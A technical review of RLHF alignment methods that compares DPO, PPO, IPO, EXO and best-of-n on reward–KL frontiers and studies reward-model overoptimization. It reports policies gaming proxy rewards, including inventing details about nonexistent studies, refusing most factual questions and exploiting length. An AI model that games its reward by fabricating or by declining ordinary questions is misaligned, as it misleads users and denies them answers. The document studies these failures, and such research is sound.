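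A policy's behaviour can change greatly while its gold reward stays flat. When asked about studies, laws and companies that did not exist, policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy learned to avoid answering, leaving 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered if they started from the Qwen model and 98% if they started from the Llama model.

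Consistent with the earlier finding, *GRAM* (2025), which introduces a new type of reward model, reports that PPO tended to exploit learned reward models more than best-of-n did in tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy.

Many newer papers run only the best-of-n half of the experiment and use it to test reward models. *APLOT* (2025) uses Qwen2.5 policies and a 27-billion-parameter gold model, and reports that gold reward rises steadily from 0 to 5 nats with its own proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) covers the same range, up to n = 405, with small Gemma policies. Of the three proxies it compares, the standard Bradley–Terry reward model gave the selected responses the highest proxy scores, but those responses had the lowest gold scores.

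## DPO against PPO on film reviews, 2023

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 and compared it with PPO on a reward–KL plot. They used a known gold reward, as Gao and colleagues had when comparing PPO with best-of-n in 2022. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO was trained on the gold reward.

### The task and the 22 runs

The policy received the first 2 to 8 tokens of an IMDb film review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. The reference policy was GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold reward.

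To make the preference data, the researchers used the reference policy to sample four continuations of each of 25,000 openings. Each opening gave six pairs, for 150,000 comparisons. In each pair, the preferred continuation was the one with the higher probability of being positive according to the classifier. DPO trained directly on these pairs. For PPO, the researchers trained a reward model on the same pairs for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy.

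The experiment also included PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, in two implementations. One was an off-the-shelf version from a public library, and the other was a custom version that normalized the rewards, used further tuned settings and drew 1,024 samples per step. The remaining baselines were supervised fine-tuning on the preferred continuations and unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting.

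The total of 22 runs is consistent with four target KLs for each of the three PPO variants, four values of β for DPO, four settings for unlikelihood training and two random seeds for supervised fine-tuning. The plot shows gold reward against KL summed over the whole response.

### Why the gap points to PPO's training

PPO with the gold reward is the most informative comparison with DPO on the plot. Its exact solution would be the tilted policy for the gold reward, and no policy can earn a higher gold reward at the same KL, so a fully optimized PPO curve would have matched or exceeded DPO's. PPO's curve fell below DPO's, so the PPO runs must have stopped short of their optimum. The gap reflects how well the two training programs worked and gives no reason to think that DPO has the better objective.

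Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO might perform poorly because it measures each response against a baseline that its value function has to learn, which can be hard. In theory, the right baseline is β·log Z, where Z is the tilted policy's normalizing constant. Subtracting it makes the updates much less noisy without changing the best policy. DPO needs no baseline because Z cancels within each pair of responses.

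The choice of target KLs may also have hurt PPO. If the classifier scores almost every review near 0 or 1, the gold reward is close to pass/fail, and a policy can get nearly the maximum reward with a KL of log(1/p) nats, where p is the fraction of the reference policy's continuations that are positive. That is 0.69 nats if half are positive and 2.30 if one in ten is. PPO's lowest target was 3 nats. A program that aims for a target KL weakens the KL penalty whenever the policy is below the target, which would have pushed PPO further from the reference than the task probably required. The plot can include PPO points below 3 nats, but they would mostly come from unfinished runs.

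### Conditions that suited DPO

The labels had no noise, so the review with the higher classifier score always won. If the classifier's probabilities were rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, a review with a score of 0.9 would beat one with a score of 0.8 only 52% of the time. With such consistent labels, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap in implicit reward between the two responses, whatever β is. The KL of a DPO run then depends on how long training lasts as well as on β, so β no longer sets how much gold reward an extra nat of KL must gain.

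The preference pairs also came from the reference policy, so DPO learned from the kind of text the policy wrote at the start of training. Public preference datasets often contain responses from other models, and this mismatch affects DPO more than PPO, which always trains on its own samples.

Each setting except the supervised baseline apparently had a single run, so the plot doesn't show how much the curves vary between random seeds. DPO's lead isn't due to extra runs, though, since PPO seems to have had twelve and DPO four.

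The researchers did not plot the best possible frontier, so we can tell that DPO was ahead of PPO but not how far its reward fell below the best possible. The result also comes from one task with short texts and a quality that a classifier can judge easily. It may not carry over to long answers or to rewards that are harder to learn.

### Best-of-n and the win-rate comparisons

The film-review sweep did not include best-of-n. If the gold reward was close to pass/fail, best-of-n would have been a strong competitor, because best-of-4 raises a 50% pass rate to 94% at a KL of 0.46 nats.

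Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with best-of-n on two other tasks, using GPT-4 to judge win rates. The first was summarizing Reddit posts, where DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Against human-written summaries, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded best-of-n's. The researchers had barely tuned DPO's β, so its result may understate how well it can perform.

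These figures are for sampling at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. PPO's win rate dropped sharply at higher temperatures, in some cases to the level of the base model, while DPO's was more stable. DPO also kept its lead on news articles, a kind of text neither model had trained on, with a win rate of 36% against PPO's 26%.

The second task was answering a single question from a user. DPO matched or beat best-of-128, and best-of-n had stopped improving by about n = 128. The comparison with PPO was weak because the researchers found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the base model. They instead used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. That substitute is doubtful, because in the 2022 experiments the gold reward of PPO and best-of-n peaked at different values and at very different KLs.

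None of these win rates can be used as a point on a reward–KL plot. At temperature 0, a model gives one fixed response to each prompt. If that response is a 35-token summary with a typical probability of 37% per token under the reference policy at temperature 1, the model's KL divergence from that policy is about 35 nats. The same model sampled at temperature 1 might be far closer to the reference policy.

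### Later frontiers on the same task

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, repeated the film-review comparison with GPT-2-large and the same classifier. Their aim was to extend DPO to other measures of drift. They considered penalties of the form

D(π, π_ref) = E_ref[ f( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ],

where the average is over responses from the reference policy and f is a convex function. The usual KL has f(u) = u·log u. For a broad class of such functions, the derivation of DPO still works, and the term β·log(π/π_ref) in the loss becomes β·f′(π/π_ref).

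With KL in the opposite direction, f′(u) is −1/u. Raising a response's probability above its reference value can then add at most β to its implied reward, while lowering it toward zero reduces the implied reward without limit. This version of DPO therefore gains little from concentrating probability on a few responses. On a dialogue dataset, it produced more varied answers than ordinary DPO but had lower alignment accuracy (54% compared with 67%).

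DPO had a higher frontier than PPO for every divergence in the film-review experiment. PPO trained on the gold reward with penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, while DPO's β stayed at 0.1. Wang and colleagues also tried PPO with the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. This improved PPO's frontier for the less common divergences, because large fluctuations in the penalty had made the value function hard to learn. The experiment supports the 2023 ranking, but it isn't a fully independent check. It used the official DPO code and a public PPO library, so a better PPO implementation might close the gap.

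In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed EXO, a method that beat both DPO and PPO. EXO draws several responses from the reference policy and constructs two distributions over them. The first weights each response according to how much more likely it is under the policy being trained than under the reference, and the second according to exp(reward/β). Training minimizes the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second.

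EXO can also learn directly from preference pairs. Let q be the probability that the policy's log-ratios assign to the recorded choice. DPO's loss is −log q, and EXO's is

q · log( q/(1−ε) ) + (1−q) · log( (1−q)/ε ),

where ε is a small constant that allows for wrong labels. With ε = 0.1, EXO's loss reaches zero at q = 0.9 and rises again beyond it. DPO's loss keeps falling as q approaches 1.

The film-review test again used GPT-2-large, with 512 test openings and four continuations of each. The gold reward was the classifier's log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which keeps growing as the classifier becomes more certain, so the heights of these curves are not comparable with those from 2023. EXO reached a higher gold reward than DPO at equal KL when both were trained on the same pairs. It also reached a higher gold reward than PPO and a generalized form of DPO when all three were trained on a learned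 reward model.

The first result shows that DPO did not reach the highest possible reward on this task. It doesn't isolate the reason, because EXO's loss differs from DPO's in both the direction of its KL and its allowance for wrong labels. The comparison between EXO and generalized DPO is better controlled because both methods match the same soft targets.

Ji and colleagues also tested the methods on Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, and PPO did much better than DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged each method's summary better than one from the reference policy, and better than the preferred summary in the dataset.

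| Method | Win rate against reference policy | Win rate against preferred summary |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, from pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| DPO, from a reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| EXO, from pairs | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| Best-of-128 | 83.5% | 60.0% |
| EXO, from a reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% |

Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO ahead of both PPO and best-of-n on the same kind of summaries. Sampling temperature is unlikely to explain why Ji and colleagues found the reverse, because they sampled at 0.8, and higher temperatures had hurt PPO more than DPO in the earlier study. The two groups used different models, baselines and training programs, any of which could have changed the order.

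### When DPO and PPO share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO and PPO as optimizing the same objective, but Ji and colleagues show that the two differ in the direction of a KL divergence. PPO's objective is equivalent to minimizing KL(π || π_β), where π_β is the tilted policy, while generalized DPO, given enough samples per prompt, minimizes KL(π_β || π). Both divergences are zero at the tilted policy, so the two methods have the same optimum if the model can represent that policy exactly. A real language model may not be able to, and the two methods then approximate it differently.

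Suppose the tilted policy gives two good responses a probability of 49.5% each and a bad one 1%, but the model can represent only two distributions. One gives 98% to the first good response and 1% to each of the others, and the second gives a third to each of the three.

| Model's choice | KL(π_β \|\| π), as in DPO | KL(π \|\| π_β), as in PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on one good response | 1.59 | 0.63 |
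| Even split | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The DPO direction favours the even split, which produces the bad response a third of the time, while the PPO direction favours the concentrated policy, which has the higher value of reward minus β·KL. A limited model trained with DPO could therefore fall below the frontier even if training worked perfectly. This makes DPO's lead over PPO in 2023 stronger evidence that the PPO runs were poorly optimized.

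Gaps in the preference data can also lead DPO and PPO to different policies. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. In the data's only comparison, the first response beats the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two responses, so a policy that gives the first response 10%, the second 0% and the third 90% minimizes it. PPO could never reach this policy, because its KL from the reference policy would be infinite.

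A language model gives every response some probability above zero, so the KL is finite, but it can still be large. If the reference gives the third response a probability of one in a million, the DPO policy in the example has a KL of about 12.2 nats, and the DPO loss does not reflect it. PPO's penalty would, because PPO samples from the current policy during training. This risk was small in the film-review experiment because the pairs came from the reference policy and covered its usual output well.

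In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) go further and claim to prove that DPO does not target the tilted policy. This claim is hard to reconcile with the standard derivation when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data cover every response. Under those conditions, a policy minimizes the loss when its log-ratios reproduce the true preference probabilities, and only the tilted policy does this for every pair.

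### What tuning does to PPO

If PPO lost in 2023 because of its training, better training should help it. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of three changes. The first rescales PPO's advantages, which measure how far each response exceeded the value function's prediction. The second uses a larger batch of samples per update, and the third lets the reference model for the KL penalty slowly follow the policy. The table shows results as the changes are added one at a time. A separate reward model scores dialogue, and the other columns give the share of programming problems solved in 5 attempts for APPS (introductory level) and 1,000 for CodeContests.

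| Model | Dialogue reward | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

On code, the baseline version of PPO made the model worse than before training, while the full version improved it substantially. Someone who tested only the baseline might have concluded that PPO doesn't work for code. On dialogue, tuning hardly mattered, and baseline PPO already scored well above DPO's 0.611. When GPT-4 compared answers from the tuned PPO model and DPO directly, it chose PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied.

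On CodeContests, a model trained with DPO for one epoch on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, which it had not written itself, solved no problems and often produced meaningless code. Several rounds of DPO on the model's own programs gave better results, but still worse than the supervised model's. The contrast with film reviews fits the view that DPO depends heavily on pairs resembling the policy's own output.

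These scores do not show where tuned PPO would lie on a reward–KL plot. The moving reference is a particular concern because it lets the policy drift much further from the original model at the same penalty, so some of the improvement may have come from higher KL. Rescaled advantages and larger batches are more likely to raise the frontier. But batch size alone probably does not explain the 2023 result, because Rafailov and colleagues' version of PPO already used 1,024 samples per step, while Xu and colleagues' baseline used a batch of 64.

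Details not normally considered tuning can also move PPO's frontier. In the 2025 experiments by Amini and colleagues, changing only the KL estimator put one set of reinforcement learning runs mostly ahead of another.

### Ranking the methods by benchmark scores

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the more practical question of which method produces the better general assistant. They trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with DPO and with PPO on the same five preference datasets, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks.

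PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The mean difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant. PPO's lead was largest in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), while DPO was 2.5 points ahead in truthfulness. PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain.

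Benchmark averages can favour PPO even if DPO gains more reward per nat, because each method can use as much KL as improves its score. Ivison and colleagues found it important to tune PPO's KL penalty, and the best setting depended on the reward model. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO worked well at lower penalties than with a 13-billion-parameter one. Tuning the penalty is a sensible way to build a good model, but it means comparing the methods at whatever KL each one reached.

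Training data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 when trained on one set of chatbot comparisons to 61.0 when trained on the best synthetic dataset. PPO's results also varied widely with its training prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO scored 64.1. PPO with a large reward model scored 65.8, but only 58.9 after the researchers added mathematics and coding prompts to its training mix.

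## Online against offline training at equal KL, 2024

Comparisons between DPO and PPO change several things at once, including the loss, the reward model and the source of the training responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the loss fixed and changes only the training data. The online runs use responses newly generated by the current policy, as PPO does, while the offline runs use a fixed set of preference pairs, as DPO does. At equal KL, the online policies generally have higher win rates.

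This result was not obvious in advance. In most reinforcement learning, online training has an advantage because it collects new true rewards. Here, the online method got its feedback from a proxy trained on the same preference pairs that the offline method used directly, so it had no extra information about what the judge preferred. The proxy could also introduce its own errors.

### One loss, two sources of data

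The experiment used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, let the margin be

m = log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)].

This is how far training has shifted the odds toward the preferred response, on a logarithmic scale. The IPO loss is

( m − 1/(2β) )².

The paper's main text gives IPO's target margin as β/2, but its appendix implies 1/(2β), which also fits its description of β as the strength of regularization. Under the appendix's formula, the target margin is 5 at β = 0.1, so the odds should shift by a factor of e⁵, or 148. At β = 1, they should shift by a factor of only 1.6. Unlike DPO's loss, IPO's rises again once the margin passes the target.

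Each step of online training sampled two responses to a prompt from the policy, ranked them with a proxy preference model, and updated the policy with the IPO loss. Offline training applied the same loss to pairs from the dataset.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL, although Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL to compare how much different algorithms optimize. The 2024 design avoids much of what made the 2022 comparison between PPO and best-of-n hard to interpret. In that comparison, only PPO changed the model's weights, and its KL was measured while best-of-n's was calculated from a formula. Tang and colleagues used the same starting policy, loss and KL estimator for both kinds of training, so a gap between the curves is much easier to attribute to the data. PPO would have been a poor choice for this test because it is designed for fresh samples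 and has no obvious offline version.

### The curves

The four tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue tasks from Anthropic's datasets, and answering prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For each task, the researchers trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original data and used it to relabel all the pairs. Offline training used these gold labels, while online training used a proxy preference model trained on the same labels. The proxy model and the policies each had 770 million parameters. All the models came from the T5 family, which was already old in 2024.

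The vertical axis was the win rate against a fixed baseline, judged by the gold model on 2,048 prompts. The baseline was a policy trained online with the gold model instead of a proxy, so a policy with a 50% win rate would match one that had direct access to the judge. To estimate KL, the researchers sampled one response to each of 256 prompts and used the low-variance method that Amini and colleagues later analysed.

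On all four tasks, win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, for both online and offline training. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL, and its peak win rate was higher on every task. The gap was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

Online and offline training did not get equal tuning. The online curves came from a single setting, with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 4,000 steps. For offline training, the researchers pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, up to 18 combinations. Pooling favours offline training, since extra runs can only raise its envelope. Online training still led, and more tuning might have widened its lead. However, the online setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on summarization, which could have contributed to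 the large gap on that task. The researchers did no such tuning for helpfulness, where the gap was also large.

The comparison does not account for compute. Online training has to generate every response and run a second model to evaluate it, so offline training could still be the better choice when compute is limited.

### Which explanations failed

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, in batches of 32, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run apart from small numerical differences. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the policy came much closer to the online one. Light shuffling did no harm. Coverage alone therefore can't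 explain most of the gap. It also matters that the policy trains on a response while it is still likely to write something similar.

Another possibility was that the responses in the offline data were not good enough. The researchers replaced them with pairs written by the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and labelled the pairs with the gold model. Policies trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the reference policy. A plausible reason is that learning which of two excellent summaries is better does not teach a mediocre policy to prefer excellent summaries to its own.

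Further tests with other pairs fit this explanation. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the reference policy. Pairs with one response from the reference policy and one from an early online policy, saved after 800 steps, did about as well as the original data. Pairs from this early policy and the final one did worse, even though their responses also differed widely in quality. The original data was hard to beat, probably because the reference policy had been fine-tuned on those same responses and wrote similar text. A developer can get some of the benefit of online training by repeatedly collecting new pairs from the current policy and training offline on them.

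The researchers also considered whether the offline policies did worse because they were less able to tell good responses from bad. A policy can act as a classifier by choosing the response whose probability has risen more relative to the reference policy. On the preference data, offline policies were 60% to 70% accurate and the proxy preference models 70% to 90%, but the online policies, which produced better responses, scored below 50%. Among offline policies, accuracy correlated little with win rate, so improving their accuracy would probably not have closed the gap.

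None of the policies could classify pairs of their own responses significantly better than chance. A policy that fully optimized the gold preferences would do this perfectly if those preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model. The online curves were therefore probably well below the best possible frontier.

To test whether the gap was specific to losses that compare two responses, Tang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, which they call the best-of-2 loss. Online training still did better on two of the three reported tasks, but on Chatbot Arena offline training did as well or slightly better. With this loss, unlike with IPO, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as training online.

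The theory of best-of-n offers a possible explanation. If the pairs come from the reference policy, fine-tuning on the winners leads toward the best-of-2 policy, which has a KL of at most 0.19 nats from the reference and beats it at most 67% of the time. Online training repeats this step from successively improved policies, so it can far exceed both limits. The shuffled online pairs include winners from the later policies, so a policy trained on them can imitate those improvements directly.

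The gap between ordinary offline training and online training shrank only slowly as policies grew to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and it did not close. On two of three tasks, training on the shuffled online pairs caught up with online training considerably faster as policies grew. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap in large models than in the 770-million-parameter ones.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

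The win rates of DPO and IPO fall at high KL, even though neither method has a separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this decline across losses and model sizes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They use "direct alignment algorithms" to mean methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss, max(0, 1 − β·m), has zero gradient once β·m exceeds 1.

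The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained each with seven values of β for one pass through 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three losses, the win rate generally rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of the data, then got worse as their KL kept growing. At that peak, the model had not yet seen any pair twice, so memorizing repeated examples can't be the main cause of the decline.

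The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had higher win rates and was less prone to overoptimization, showing little or none with IPO. IPO also reached lower KLs than DPO or SLiC at the same β. In a further test, which used Google's Gemma 2 2B on dialogue, DPO and SLiC showed a similar decline.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the 2022 PPO law, d·(α − β·log d) with d = √KL, using win rate in place of gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using √KL instead of KL. Because the best-of-n law is also quadratic in d, the data does not show that direct alignment follows the PPO law rather than the best-of-n law.

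Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so a result near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is hardly precise enough to separate such similar curves. The law also gives zero at the reference policy, which is right for a gain in reward but not for a win rate, because the reference policy wins some of its comparisons.

### Why preference pairs leave room for drift

A direct alignment method trains an implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), which serves as a proxy. Rafailov and colleagues found that, within a given model size, neither this reward's accuracy on preference pairs nor the training loss predicted the win rate well. Tang and colleagues found a similar result for classification accuracy.

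Preference pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. In a three-response example from Xu and colleagues, a policy can minimize DPO's loss while giving most of its probability to a response absent from the data. Rafailov and colleagues show that this can also happen when the data contains conflicting judgments.

The same thing happened in a small simulation in which a neural network chose one of three actions at each step. After supervised training on three sequences, the researchers trained it on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. The preferred sequence also sometimes lost much of its probability.

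Tang and colleagues also found a loss of probability in language models, where preferred responses became less likely in all their experiments, and most of all in offline training. DPO can widen its margin by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

This decline is not always a fault. If the reference policy was fine-tuned on the preferred responses, those responses resemble its own samples, so their average log-ratio is roughly −KL(π_ref || π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this divergence. Win rate again rose and then fell as the preferred responses lost more probability.

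### Length regularization

DPO policies tend to write longer responses as training continues, because people and GPT-4 often favour length. To counter this, Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the objective for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the frontier, but the win rate still peaked and fell, and overoptimization may have become worse. At low KL, the corrected policies did worse than ordinary DPO, although they had higher win rates when the comparison was adjusted for length.

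Length is only one of the features that a policy can exploit. It explained more of the variation in implicit reward for smaller models and for policies with smaller KL budgets. The paper suggests that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length.

### Different offline losses, similar curves

The choice of offline loss seems to matter less than the source of the data. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared six losses that depend only on z = β·m. Three correspond to DPO, IPO and SLiC, and three come from older work on classification. The researchers trained small T5 policies on summarization, with an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model. They varied β and the learning rate and saved checkpoints throughout 20,000 training steps.

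| Loss | Formula | β with the highest win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | about 1 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | about 1 |
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | mostly about 10 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | mostly about 10 |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | mostly about 10 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | mostly about 10 |

All six losses gave similar curves of gold win rate against KL, with peaks of about the same height at about the same KL. The curves would have looked quite different plotted against β, because the same β restrains a policy more under some losses than others. The definition of β also varies between experiments. IPO's target margin here is 1/β, which is twice as large as in the online–offline experiment for the same β.

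Part of this difference comes from how the losses behave near the reference policy, where m is small. There, any smooth loss f(z) acts like the squared loss with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. For DPO, f′(0) = −1/2 and f″(0) = 1/4, so the factor is 1/2, and DPO needs twice IPO's β to have the same effect. The difference in the experiment is larger, probably because of how the losses behave at large margins. The squared loss pushes a margin back once it passes the target, while the logistic loss keeps pushing it up, though more and more weakly.

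*Generalized Preference Optimization* also explains how online and offline training restrain a policy differently. Near the reference policy, the loss penalizes the policy in proportion to the average of m². If the pairs are the policy's own samples, reducing this average pushes the policy in the same direction as reducing its KL. If they come from a fixed dataset, the penalty applies only to responses in that dataset, and the policy can drift on other responses without being penalized.

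In the summarization runs, the KL at first rose with the average of m²/2, growing from about 0.3 to 32 nats as that average grew from about 0.03 to 3. With small β, the policies moved further from the reference and the relationship weakened. An offline loss can therefore keep a policy close to the reference if β is large, but it controls KL less well when the policy has moved far away, which is also where overoptimization appears.

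### Reweighting the offline data

If the problem is that the policy has moved away from the data, one remedy is to give more weight to the pairs that it would still write. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiplied the loss on each pair by

[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] · [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)],

up to a maximum value. If both responses are now a tenth as likely as they were under the reference policy, the pair's weight is 1/100. Without the maximum, and if the reference policy can produce every response that the trained policy can, the weighted loss equals the online loss on average.

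Llama 3.2 3B was trained on Reddit summaries for two epochs, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version did not decline, and its KL stopped growing at around 30 nats. At β = 0.1, the weighted version had a higher KL and a higher win rate than the other methods.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that importance sampling worked because responses in the data lose weight as they become less likely under the policy, so training gradually stops. The best maximum weight was only about 2.7, so the method could reduce a pair's influence far more than increase it. Their explanation is simpler than the idea that the method imitated online training, which is probably wrong. At 30 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, times more likely under that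 policy than under the reference. A fixed dataset from the reference policy contains practically no such responses, and weighting cannot supply them.

The benefit was modest on other tasks. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 chose the weighted model's responses over the dataset's preferred responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, the weighted model's win rate was 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for ordinary DPO and 6.9% for χ-PO, another modification of DPO. These results come from a full epoch of training at one value of β, so stopping DPO earlier might have achieved some of the same gain. The experiment did not include online training, so it does not show how much of the online–offline gap the method closes.

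### How DPO's lead over PPO can also hold

In the 2023 film-review experiment, DPO reached a higher frontier than PPO, although DPO trained offline and PPO online. The table compares that experiment with the one by Tang and colleagues.

| | Film reviews, 2023 | Same loss online and offline, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline method | DPO | IPO |
| Online method | PPO | IPO |
| Labels for offline training | From the gold classifier | From the gold preference model |
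| Feedback for online training | Learned reward model or the gold classifier itself | Learned preference model |
| Task | Short, positive film reviews | Summaries and dialogue |
| Higher frontier | Offline | Online |

The two results are compatible because the 2023 experiment compared two complete training programs, while the 2024 experiment measured the effect of fresh samples with the loss held fixed. Fresh samples can help even if a particular version of PPO has other problems that outweigh the benefit.

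PPO lost on film reviews even when it trained on the true reward, and online IPO won even when it trained on a proxy, so errors in a learned proxy do not explain the reversal. PPO's loss with the true reward points to weak optimization. Online IPO avoids one suspected cause of this weakness because it needs no value function.

Clean labels helped DPO on film reviews, but offline IPO was also trained on its judge's labels and still lost. Label quality is more likely to matter in the comparison with the 2024 study of direct alignment, where DPO learned from human choices and GPT-4 scored the results. People choose inconsistently and may favour features such as length, so a policy that fits their choices closely can score worse with GPT-4. The film-review experiment avoided this problem because the same classifier labelled the pairs and scored the policies.

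How far a policy must move from the reference policy may matter most. Many of the reference policy's film reviews were probably positive already, so DPO could gain much of the available reward within a few nats. At that distance, the policy still writes text similar to its training pairs, which were sampled from the reference policy. Offline training works best here because its penalty acts much like a KL penalty. Summaries and helpful answers can improve in more ways, and a policy that moves further to make those improvements soon writes responses that its fixed dataset does not cover.

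Tuning may also have contributed. PPO's target KLs may have been too high for film reviews, while online IPO used a setting that earlier work had refined. Training DPO on fresh samples in the film-review task, with the classifier choosing the preferred response, would separate the effect of online data from that of PPO.

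## Whether equal KL means equal optimization pressure

Two methods at the same KL have the same limit on how much reward they can gain, so Tang and colleagues had good reason to compare training methods at equal KL. But one method may have selected for reward much more strongly than the other, so Gao and colleagues also had good reason to warn against judging optimization by KL.

### The limit that KL sets for every method

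If the reference policy's rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than σ·√(2·KL), which the tilted policy achieves. This limit is the same for PPO, DPO, best-of-n and any other method. It is higher only if the reference policy's rewards have heavier tails. For one family of such distributions, Mroueh gives a limit of σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c increases as the tail gets heavier.

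KL also limits how often a policy can do anything that the reference policy rarely does. If the reference policy flatters the user in one response in 1,000, a policy with a KL of 1 nat from it can do so in at most 22% of responses. This limit again applies to every method.

These results support comparing methods at equal KL, because the method that gains more reward is closer to a limit that both share. They give much less support for treating equal KL as equal optimization pressure, because a policy can reach a given KL with a reward far below the limit.

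### One scaling law for best-of-n and tilting

Aouad and colleagues offer the most recent support for treating KL as a common measure. They describe KL as the optimization effort and ask how much of it a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, KL) ),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

They derive the law from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent Gaussian gold reward, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The policy learns about rewards only from M comparisons. Its gain is then at most

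σ·√( 2·min( KL, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The KL part is the limit given above. The data part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so it can do no better than the best of those 2pM.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, the limit stops rising at 11.0 nats, where it equals 4.7σ. Ten times as much data would move that point to 13.3 nats and raise the limit by only 10%. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets for which an optimized policy comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when both M and KL are large.

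A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained ten proxies in each setting, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a 4-billion-parameter reference policy and optimized against each proxy using best-of-n and tilting, which weighted each response in the pool by exp(reward/β). For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n or β and fitted a straight line to these peaks as a function of √(log M).

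| Proxy size | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noise-free | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 1.7 billion | Noise-free | 0.989 | 0.989 |
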